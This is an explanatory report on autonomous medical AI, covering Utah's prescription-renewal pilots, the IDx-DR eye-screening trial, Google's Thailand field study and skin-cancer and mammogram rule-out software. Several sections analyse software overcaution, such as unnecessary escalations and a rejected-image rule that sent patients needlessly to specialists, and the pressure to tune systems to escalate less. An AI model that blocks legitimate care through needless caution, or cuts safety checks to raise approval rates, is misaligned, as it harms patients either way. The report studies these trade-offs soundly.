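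Any single agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether the doctor wants a routine blood test or spots signs of internal bleeding. For Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce says reviewers assess the risk of each disagreement using an established academic scoring procedure. In an update about three months into the pilot, the office reported that the company had rated all its disagreements as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These ratings are more informative than the agreement rate, but Doctronic supplied them itself.

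Nolla's two-part standard handles the problem best. It requires 95% agreement, which leaves room for dermatologists to reasonably differ over which cream to try first. The software must be right every time on questions where they shouldn't differ, such as whether to prescribe tretinoin to a patient who has said she is pregnant. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. That rate would meet Nolla's threshold for agreement but not Legion's.

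The requirement of no missed hard stops is a weak test if few patients trigger one. Suppose that 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients have an excluding condition such as pregnancy, and the software catches all 10. Software that misses a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10. Testing the software on invented patients would provide far more evidence at no risk to anyone. According to the FAQ, outside firms and academic organizations stress-test the guardrails in pilots like Nolla's.

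### What can 250 cases show?

In the three-month update, the office also said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside security testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

If the software handles 250 cases without serious harm to anyone, that record rules out only rates of serious harm above about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1.2%, each case would have a 98.8% chance of avoiding serious harm, and the chance of 250 such cases in a row would be 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 cases without serious harm.

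A rate of 1.2% would be alarming for a routine renewal. In a service handling 100,000 renewals a year, 1,200 people would be seriously harmed. Nothing suggests that Doctronic's rate is anywhere near that high, but 250 cases are too few to rule that out.

The first stage can show even less about the software than this suggests, because a doctor approved every renewal before it went out. A lack of harm shows only that the software and the doctor were safe together. The doctors had doubts about 9% of the recommended renewals, and some of those might have caused harm without a doctor's review.

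Another problem is that harm can take time to appear. The software can renew a drug for 90 days, and a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not become ill until well after that. The contract sets the length of the first two stages by number of patients, with no minimum number of months, so a popular service could get through 250 patients before any slow harm appeared. Harm that does appear may not be the software's fault, since some people on clot-preventing drugs will bleed no matter who renews the prescription. To tell whether the software was responsible, the state would need a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors handle the renewals.

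Chance also affects whether the software meets the agreement thresholds. If Legion's software has a true agreement rate of exactly 98%, it will average five disagreements in 250 cases. It passes only with four or fewer, which happens about 44% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing each stage for several true rates, assuming that cases are independent and the rate stays constant.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first stage (at most 4 disagreements in 250) | Chance of passing the second stage (at most 9 in 1,000) |
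|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The first stage lets through a fair amount of software that doesn't meet its standard. The second stage catches nearly all of it, but during that stage the software is already sending prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. If the true agreement rate were 98%, doctors would disagree with about 20 of the 1,000 decisions and would find out only afterward.

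To be 95% confident after 250 cases that the true agreement rate is above 98%, the state could allow at most one disagreement. That limit would fail a lot of good software, since a program with a true rate of 99% would pass only about 29% of the time. Reviewing more cases before release would let the state set a bar that is both demanding and fair.

The FAQ doesn't say whether a company that misses the first threshold can try again with the next 250 patients. If it can, the threshold is even weaker, because software with a true rate of 98% would pass at least once in two attempts about 68% of the time.

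Nolla's first stage is smaller, so chance could affect its result even more. If it counts one prescription for each of 100 patients, software with a true agreement rate of 94% would still reach the required 95% about 44% of the time.

### Agreement is not correctness

An agreement rate measures how often a doctor would have made the same decision as the software, but both can be wrong. Shared errors are especially likely in the Utah pilot because the reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention something that was also missing from the pharmacy records, neither the software nor the doctor could take it into account.

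Atenolol is a blood pressure drug that slows the heart. According to the office's May memorandum, a patient's full medical record may show a trend toward a dangerously slow pulse or low blood pressure that would not appear in pharmacy records. If the patient feels well, the software recommends renewal, the doctor approves it, and the case counts as an agreement, even though a doctor with the full record might have stopped the drug. If this happened to 5 patients in 250, the agreement rate could still be 100% while 2% of the renewals were wrong.

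The doctors who wanted more information in 9% of cases may have been the most careful reviewers, but their requests lowered the agreement rate. If the state treats a high agreement rate as the goal, a company does better with reviewers who ask fewer questions.

The reviewing doctors may also be inclined to agree with the software. They work for the company, and they are approving a recommendation the software has already made rather than deciding on the renewal from scratch. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, particularly after it has been right many times. The state could measure this by slipping in cases where the software's recommendation is deliberately wrong and counting how many the doctors catch.

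Finding out whether the renewals were correct requires checking what happened to the patients. For example, the state could pick a random sample of them, obtain their full records and order any overdue blood tests. The contract requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes only if it becomes aware of them, and it may never hear about a patient who ends up in a hospital elsewhere. The state is tracking outcomes, but the office said in its three-month update it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later stages, once the company had further established safety.

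### The incentive to escalate less

Doctronic's first benchmark is its approval rate, which the contract defines as eligible renewal requests approved without modification. The rate is worth tracking because software that escalated every patient would be useless, even though it would never make a dangerous renewal. But treating a higher rate as better performance would be a problem, because the easiest way to raise it is to escalate fewer patients. The contract doesn't specify what rate is desirable, or whether a rate can be too high.

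Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, using the escalations that doctors judged overly cautious. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes. It added that reducing overcaution without compromising safety would eventually improve access, but said "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

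The state's patience makes sense given the numbers. For every 100 requests, doctors judged about 9 escalations unnecessary and 19 appropriate. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a doctor's time and may delay the patient's drug. If tuning eliminated all 9 unnecessary escalations but also 1 of the appropriate ones, one patient in every 100 would get a renewal when they should have seen a doctor. That trade would be much easier to accept for an allergy spray than for apixaban.

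Doctronic's agreement seems to reward the company for escalating less, although the office's FAQ says the agreements ensure that a company "gains nothing by escalating less." Besides meeting the approval benchmark, each drug group needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance. If only renewals recommended by the software count toward that total, the company needs about 347 requests at a 72% approval rate. Without the overly cautious escalations, the rate would be about 81% and the company would need only about 310. It would also pay for fewer hours of doctors' time. The office can remove some of the incentive by refusing to approve an advance, but that depends on its judgment rather than the agreement's terms.

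Tuning also makes the earlier evidence less useful. If doctors review 250 cases and the company then changes when the software escalates, those 250 cases describe the old version. The contract provides for regular updates to safety parameters and for training that takes clinical outcomes into account, but it doesn't restart the count after such a change. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, has a similar concern, that vendors may significantly change a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

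One remedy is to test every new version before release on a fixed set of past cases, including the ones in which doctors insisted on escalation. If the new version approves a renewal that doctors had stopped, the company would have to explain why or return to prospective review. The company shouldn't use those cases for tuning, or the software could learn to handle them and still fail on similar patients.

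### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

It isn't publicly clear whether Doctronic's agreement continued past October 2026. The contract had a 12-month term, and the last party signed it on October 24, 2025. At least 30 days before the end, the company could request one extension of up to 12 months, and the office had to decide before the term expired. In late October 2026, the FAQ still listed that month as the end of the pilot. It said any continuation was up to the office but reported no decision. The FAQ also says the office may grant up to two extensions, but the contract allows only one.

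If the agreement did end, the permission ended with it, and Doctronic had 30 days to give the state a written report on any harm to users, complaints and legal action. The office must also report to the legislature before November 30 each year on its findings and the agreements in place. Those two reports are the most likely places to find out what happened.

No one has publicly reported that any Doctronic drug group has left the first stage. The state hasn't published how many prescriptions each group has reached, so an outsider can't tell whether the anticoagulants are at 10 prescriptions or 240.

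The independent evaluation is also unfinished, as far as the public record shows. In its slides for the medical board, the state reported that the evaluation had begun and would include third-party validation of Doctronic's reported data, but gave no findings. On October 5, 2026, Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). According to the FAQ, third-party evaluators will now vet new proposals. Until the evaluators publish findings, the 91% and 97% figures rest on the judgments of doctors working for Doctronic, whose software they were reviewing.

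## Why was software allowed to diagnose diabetic eye disease on its own?

Before it could be sold in the United States, IDx-DR had to pass a harder test than Utah's renewal software did. Its maker set the passing scores in advance, and outside experts graded the same patients without seeing the software's results. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorized in any field of medicine. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed the product LumineticsCore.

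The task suited software partly because many patients would probably have had no eye exam without it. Diabetic retinopathy often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, but treatment works best early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the company-funded study behind the authorization, reports that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams.

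The software can also get most of the information it needs from a standard photograph of the retina, which shows the signs of retinopathy (tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, fatty deposits). Doctronic's program, by contrast, has to ask patients what has changed since their last prescription. Researchers had long graded the signs of retinopathy on an accepted severity scale. US guidelines already recommended that patients with no retinopathy or a mild form come back in a year, and that those with more severe retinopathy or macular edema (swelling at the center of the retina) see a specialist. The software only has to sort patients into these two groups.

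Both false alarms and missed cases seemed tolerable. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA reasoned that a false alarm leads only to an eye exam, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening gives another chance to catch it. Doctors also missed many cases, so the standard to match wasn't very high. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same severity scale.

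### The intended use, line by line

The FDA's statement of intended use allows health care providers to use IDx-DR to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. The warnings and the FDA's announcement (2018) add further exclusions. Nearly all of these exclusions correspond to patients or equipment that were not in the trial.

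| Limit | What the trial can and can't support |
|---|---|
| Adults | It enrolled nobody under 22, and the company's request didn't draw on data from children |
| Diabetes already diagnosed | Every participant had diabetes, so it couldn't show whether the software can screen for diabetes itself |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | It was designed for people without one |
| No persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters | It excluded people with these symptoms |
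| No known macular edema, severe or proliferative retinopathy, radiation damage or blocked retinal vein | It excluded people with these diagnoses |
| No previous laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye | It excluded people with a history of retinal treatment |
| Not pregnant | The published exclusions don't mention pregnancy, but the trial tested each patient's eyes at only one point in time |
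| Topcon NW400 camera only | All the software's images came from this model |
| Diabetic retinopathy only | It wasn't large enough to measure accuracy on other eye diseases |

Some of these exclusions would make sense whatever the trial had covered. For example, a patient with blurred vision needs to see an eye doctor, and a reassuring result from screening software could only delay that visit.

Unlike its other exclusions, the FDA's exclusion of pregnant women is based on how quickly their retinopathy can worsen, which makes "rescreen in 12 months" dangerous advice even if the result is correct on the day. The 12-month interval comes from the guidelines, and the trial didn't test it for any patients.

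The term "health care providers" is broader than it might seem. The camera operators in the trial had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye before, and they received four hours of training. A trial with professional photographers would have provided little evidence about using the software in a family doctor's office.

Most of these limits depend on the clinic to enforce them. A photograph doesn't show whether a patient is pregnant or has started seeing floaters, so someone has to ask. The software itself enforces only a limit on image quality. If it doesn't get four adequate photographs, it reports insufficient quality instead of advising a referral or a rescreen.

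### A pass mark fixed before the trial

From January to July 2017, 10 primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes. Staff photographed each patient's eyes and submitted the images to the software. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without access to the software's results.

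The company couldn't adjust the software during the trial because an outside firm locked it beforehand and kept the results and images from the company until the end. This kind of program calls a case positive above a certain cutoff, and lowering the cutoff catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A company that can choose the cutoff after seeing the results can pick whichever one looks best, and if it can also choose the pass mark, it is very unlikely to fail.

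IDx had discussed its targets with the FDA beforehand. For sensitivity and specificity there were two figures, a floor that the trial had to rule out statistically and a higher target:

| Measure | Floor | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | None | 80% | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

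Abràmoff and colleagues write that the software exceeded its goal of 85% sensitivity. The estimate did, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial established that the true sensitivity is well above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. The specificity result is stronger because its entire confidence interval is above the target.

The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it. The 25 people it missed were about 1 in 23 of the 581 it cleared, and most of them had less dangerous disease. Photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the software flagged 37 of them, including all 16 with the proliferative form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Adding the retinal scans raised the number of patients with sight-threatening disease to 51, of whom the software caught 47.

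Diabetic eye disease was more common in the trial than it would be in an ordinary clinic because, partway through, the organizers recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough positive cases. About 32% of those recruits had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other participants. In a clinic where the disease is less common, a negative result would be somewhat more reliable and a positive result somewhat less reliable.

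A nearly identical version of the software had scored 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Likely causes of the drop of about 10 points include that clinic staff with four hours of training took the pictures, and that the Wisconsin readers had images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, so they could find damage outside its view. The laboratory score would have been a poor guide to how the software performed on patients in clinics.

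### When the software refuses to answer

Refusing a bad image is a form of escalation that is simple to specify, because the software checks whether the photographs are in focus, properly exposed and aimed at the right part of the retina. It doesn't have to estimate how likely its diagnosis is to be right. In the trial, staff had three attempts to get usable images. If those failed, they used drops to widen the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. A patient who still has no result after drops should see an eye care provider.

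In the trial, 24% of patients needed the drops, and 33 of the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin readers graded got no result from the software. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher proportion than among the other patients. A clinic that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would have missed the disease in those ten.

The 96.1% success rate depended on that whole procedure. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software without drops on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, and allowed no retakes once staff had submitted the images. They wanted to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor present, where drops carry a small risk of causing acute glaucoma. More than a third of patients got no result, because staff couldn't get images from 10.5% and the software rejected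 the images of another 26.1%.

The third of patients without a diagnosis averaged over 60 years old, compared with 46 for those who got one. Small pupils and cataracts, which become more common with age, were common reasons for failure. Practice also made a difference. One medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

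A second comparison, *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (2025), found much the same. Of 1,716 patients, a third either lacked the required photographs or had ones that IDx-DR couldn't analyze. A rival program, RetCAD, gave a score to every patient who had any images, 94% of the total. It recommended excluding some eyes because of poor image quality, but still scored those patients. IDx-DR withholds a result when image quality is too poor, whereas a rushed clinic could easily use RetCAD's score and ignore the warning.

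Screening in primary care can work better than it did in Karlsburg. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a deployment in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and under 2% needed pupil-dilating drops.

### Google's field study in Thailand

It is only safe for the software to give no diagnosis if there is somewhere sensible to send the patient. Google learned this in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics there that used the company's retinopathy software. Nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist and could wait up to 10 weeks for an answer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The software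 could in principle answer within 10 minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

In practice, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some clinics had slow internet connections that kept patients waiting. Under the study's original rules, every patient with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them.

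The rule made patients travel to a specialist when bad lighting spoiled their images, and it used up scarce specialist appointments. It had looked cautious because it sent every doubtful case to a human. Google changed the rule. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patient's records, and patients traveled only if the specialist thought it necessary.

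Google's software was also stricter about image quality than human readers in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports that the software judged 20.9% of patients' photographs unusable for grading retinopathy, while expert graders rejected 13.1%. Many of the cases the software refused probably need only a person to look at the same photograph.

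In a larger study of the Thai program, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists read every image from the 7,651 patients as a safeguard. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The program referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unusable images or poor vision.

### Accuracy and uptake since 2018

Among the Karlsburg patients who got a result, IDx-DR's grade matched the eye doctor's only 54% of the time. It was too severe in 41% of cases and too mild in about 5%. These results aren't directly comparable with the trial's, which were much better. The European version sorts patients into four grades, so calling a healthy eye "mild" counts as an error. The US version gives patients with healthy eyes and patients with mild disease the same advice, to come back in a year. A single ophthalmologist examined each Karlsburg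 patient, and ophthalmologists often disagree about the milder grades. For severe disease, which matters most, sensitivity was 94% among patients with a result, and the software rated only two severe cases too low.

EyeArt, a rival that the FDA cleared in 2020, has the largest body of evidence. An analysis that pooled 17 studies and about 163,000 examinations found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% (Glance, 2025). At those rates, the program misses few patients but wrongly flags about 19 of every 100 people without the disease. Whether that many false positives is acceptable depends on how many specialists are available to check them, so it was a bigger problem in Thailand than in most US cities.

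These programs have screened few American patients. The billing code for automated retinal analysis appeared 3,440 times among the 154,136 diabetic eye imaging claims that Glance describes, or about 2%. Fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had eye imaging of any kind, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its software, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), but that count doesn't show how many patients each clinic screens. The same source notes that the company takes on liability by contract.

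### Did the referred patients see a specialist?

Detecting retinopathy protects a patient's sight only if the patient then gets treatment. The best-designed US test of this involved patients outside the software's permitted age range. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either to an AI exam during their clinic visit or to a referral to an eye care provider, with some education about why it mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months.

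The 100% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because these patients had agreed to take part and were already in the building. Having patients already there is also the main advantage of putting the camera in that location.

The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients in the AI group, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, although people who have just learned that something may be wrong have more reason to go. The two groups made about the same number of visits, 16 and 18, but all 16 patients who went in the AI group had a positive result, while none of the 18 in the referral group turned out to have the disease.

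Many of those positives were false, though. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the images, the software's specificity was 78.9%, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. The patients' youth is a likely reason. In the adult trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found fewer false alarms in patients over 65, probably because younger retinas reflect more light and the software can mistake the reflections for fatty deposits. The immediate reason for the age limit was the lack of data in children, but the false alarms also support it.

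The pattern is similar in adults, but the evidence is weaker. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 patients whom Johns Hopkins clinics had referred to its eye institute. Those referred through the software were more likely to attend, particularly African-American patients, who have historically had less access to eye care. This was a retrospective study of one health system and can't establish the cause, according to The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*. Abràmoff co-authored both this study and the trial in young people.

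Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues combined six studies in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) and found that referred patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend when AI had screened them. The studies varied greatly, and several also added phone calls, text reminders or education. A randomized trial in Rwanda used AI to screen everyone and varied only when patients heard the result. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those told three to five days later. Immediate results therefore help, but a human reader on a video link could provide them too.

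The FDA's summary treats referral as the outcome of a positive result, but many referred patients still go untreated, even where follow-up has improved. In one US program using IDx-DR, records showed that 35.5% of referred patients visited the university's eye institute within 90 days, up from 12% when human readers graded the photographs.

### The systems that followed

By mid-2026 three companies had FDA clearance for software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*: Digital Diagnostics, Eyenuk (which makes EyeArt) and AEYE Health. Innolitics records that when the FDA cleared AEYE-DS in 2022, its intended use kept IDx-DR's limits, with the same patients, the same threshold of disease and even the same Topcon camera. AEYE Health still had to produce its own evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening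 for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients.

The FDA has required less evidence for updates to existing software. The 2018 authorization required IDx to write a protocol defining which changes were big enough to need a new submission. In 2021 the company submitted an updated version with software and usability tests, relying on the 2017 trial instead of new clinical data, and the FDA cleared it (Innolitics reproduces the summary). According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the version cleared in 2022 had the same intended use.

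Digital Diagnostics has developed a version of the software for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. The company tested this version in a new study at eight primary care practices in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. It again registered its targets publicly and had FDA input on the design. A new study seems appropriate because the software's accuracy depends on the picture, so results from one camera are weak evidence of how well it works with a camera that captures less of the retina.

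### What about the diseases it doesn't look for?

An eye doctor examining a patient for retinopathy will also notice signs of glaucoma or macular degeneration. IDx-DR isn't designed to detect those diseases, and a patient who gets a negative result may reasonably conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip the full exam.

Abràmoff and colleagues reply that good evidence supports screening for retinopathy, but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration. They also report that the software failed to flag 6 patients in the trial with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and estimate that about 2 of the 6 had the disease. It also missed 13 patients with possible early signs of macular degeneration. Together, these were 19 of 819 patients, or 2.3%, and most of them probably had nothing that needed treatment. The paper acknowledges that the numbers are too small to settle the matter,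 and the trial had excluded people with symptoms.

The FDA dealt with the problem through warnings. The label states that the software doesn't screen for glaucoma, and that people with diabetes may be at higher risk of glaucoma and should see an eye care provider about it. The FDA's announcement adds that patients still need a complete eye exam at 40 and at 60, and whenever they have symptoms.

The makers' reply is persuasive in the case of people who never go to an eye doctor, since the software finds one disease and otherwise nobody would find any. It is weaker for patients who used to have a full exam every year and now have the photograph instead. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 85% of the young people who had the AI exam said they were likely to choose it next time, while only 57% said the same of a dilated exam by an eye care provider. At most 80 people answered, and they reported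 only what they intended to do, but the result is consistent with the critics' concern.

The FDA justified the device partly by the large number of patients who don't see an eye doctor each year. Yet when it weighed the danger of the software missing retinopathy, it counted on annual eye exams to catch some of those cases, even though the patients who most need the software are the least likely to have these exams.

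## When may software tell a patient that nothing is wrong?

Many of the patients IDx-DR clears wouldn't have seen an eye doctor that year anyway. Other programs clear patients whom a specialist would otherwise have examined, so a missed case can leave a patient worse off than without the software. In England, DERM discharges people whose family doctors suspected skin cancer. In Lithuania, ChestLink signs off normal chest X-rays. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them.

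In all three, the software clears the cases that look safest and passes the rest to a clinician, so the mistakes that nobody corrects are those where it clears a patient who is ill.

The design saves the most work where most patients are healthy. In the UK, only about 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Vara says around 97% of mammograms in breast screening are normal.

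### Where to put the cutoff

Some programs score each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer, and somebody has to choose the highest score that the software may clear alone. Researchers have estimated the consequences of different cutoffs by applying them to old mammograms with known results. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019) used 2,652 exams from earlier studies. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2020) used about 9,600, and *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 from Norway's screening program.

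| Exams studied | Scores cleared | Reading saved | Known cancers cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,652 (2019) | 1–2 | 17% | 1% |
| | 1–5 | 47% | 7% |
| About 9,600 (2020) | 1–2 | 19% | None |
| | 1–5 | 53% | 10% (7 cancers) |
| 99,489 (Norway) | 1–5 | 55% | 2.2% (15 cancers) |
| | 1–7 | 71% | 3.1% (21 cancers) |

In the Norwegian data, each further reduction in radiologists' workload misses more cancers per exam spared than the last. Clearing scores 1 to 5 spares radiologists about 3,700 exams for each cancer missed. Extending the range to 7 spares another 15,297 exams and misses 6 more cancers, or one for every 2,500 exams. A looser rule, which also cleared women with dense breasts at scores of 8 and 9, would spare a further 6,172 exams and miss 12 more cancers, or one for every 500. That last step is a poor trade-off, which isn't apparent from the looser rule's overall miss rate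 of 4.8%.

In the 2020 study, a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven missed cancers to be clearly visible, and three were 20 millimeters across. Software that performs well on average can still miss a tumor that a person would have spotted.

The right cutoff depends on how many missed cancers are acceptable to save an hour of a specialist's time, and no calculation can settle that. Each NHS trust (the body that runs a group of hospitals) can have the DERM software adjusted to its own preference for risk, according to *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026). Two patients with the same mole could therefore get different answers at different trusts.

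### Ten thousand referrals

Suppose family doctors refer 10,000 people with suspected skin cancer, 500 of whom have it, and the software has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 75%.

| | Software flags | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 485 | 15 | 500 |
| Patients without it | 2,375 | 7,125 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,860 | 7,140 | 10,000 |

The software clears 7,140 people, 15 of whom have cancer, so its negative predictive value (the share of cleared people who don't have the disease) is 99.8%. Discharging everyone would give a value of 95%, and a much worse program, with a sensitivity of 80%, would miss 100 cancers and still reach 98.6%. The measure makes poor software look even better in breast screening, where radiologists find about 7 cancers per 1,000 women and clearing everyone would give about 99.3%.

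A specificity of 75% is optimistic for DERM. NICE cites studies that found between 45% and 73%, and the maker used 42% in its own economic model. At 42%, the software would clear about 4,000 of the 10,000 people. About a quarter of the lesions also fall outside the software's limits, so it would clear only about 3,000, including about 11 with missed cancers. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* similarly estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases.

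### Skin cancer referrals in the NHS

A trained staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it to a category such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or benign. If the lesion has features of several types, the software picks the most serious. A patient with a benign result leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion. An NHS dermatologist reviews every case that DERM labels as cancer or precancer.

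DERM may not assess anyone under 18, patients with four or more lesions, or lesions wider than 2.3 centimeters. It also may not assess lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, or any obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. These limits are easy to check, but the staff taking the photographs have to apply them.

In February 2024, NHS England clarified that autonomous diagnostic software needs either a British UKCA mark at Class IIa or a European CE mark at Class III, the highest risk class. DERM already had the UKCA mark when its London maker, Skin Analytics, announced the Class III CE mark in February 2025, according to the company's *Regulatory Certification*.

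Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London was the first to drop the second check. In a pilot that began there in 2022, a dermatologist working for Skin Analytics reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged. In a September 2024 case study, the company wrote that the pilot had proven the software safe and effective, and that this review would be dropped. In March 2025 the hospital announced that it was discharging patients with benign lesions without a review by its dermatology team. By then the service had assessed more than 10,000 patients. West Middlesex University Hospital, part of the same trust, followed in July.

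NHS England advises other hospitals to consider starting with a second read by a clinician and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". The advice sets no number, whereas Utah's agreements with Legion Health and Nolla Health set a required agreement rate. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* takes the phrase to mean confidence that staff can take good photographs and apply the exclusions, since regulators have already examined the software's accuracy. This division of labor is reasonable, but a hospital could still set a limit on bad photographs.

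The first hospital to drop the check did so before NICE, which advises the NHS on what treatments and technologies to use, had reached a decision. NICE's committee at first recommended only more research. Its final guidance, issued in May 2025, allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence, with regular monitoring and a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't provide the evidence.

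The original evidence plan listed three kinds of evidence as essential: DERM's effect on dermatologists' workload, its accuracy on black and brown skin, and how its accuracy compares with that of dermatologists who read the same kind of photographs remotely. In March 2026 NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* downgraded the comparison to supporting evidence. NICE rates the existing evidence on the comparison as good but indirect. This is an odd requirement to relax, because the main safety question is whether the software misses more cancers than the people it replaces.

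### How many skin cancers does DERM miss?

The largest set of results comes from the company, Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all employees of the company, reports on 90,236 lesions with a known outcome. The table compares their results with those of studies that also measured dermatologists.

| Evidence | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity |
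|---|---|---|
| McLauchlan and colleagues, 2023–2025 | About 97–98% for each of the three main skin cancers | Not measured |
| Study NICE cites, against face-to-face examination | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Study NICE cites, against remote reading of photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Earnshaw and colleagues, Salford | 95.3% | 88.5% |

NICE found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but noted that neither of the two studies it cites had tested whether they are equivalent. In the comparison with remote reading, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, so DERM could be considerably less sensitive than remote reading.

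Earnshaw and colleagues, who work for the NHS and the University of Manchester, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital in Salford. Their accuracy figures cover only lesions that a doctor found worrying enough to biopsy, so they report a negative predictive value of 85% for DERM, while McLauchlan and colleagues report 99.5%. Counting only biopsied lesions also makes the dermatologists look worse than they were, since they had sent all of these lesions for biopsy even when cancer wasn't their first guess.

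A dermatologist reviewed the images of 311 patients for whom DERM had suggested a diagnosis, and four of them had a cancer that DERM had called benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to drop human review. Four in 311 is 1.3%, more than twice the company's rate, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. The 1.3% could also be an underestimate, because the reviewers discharged 231 of those patients without a biopsy.

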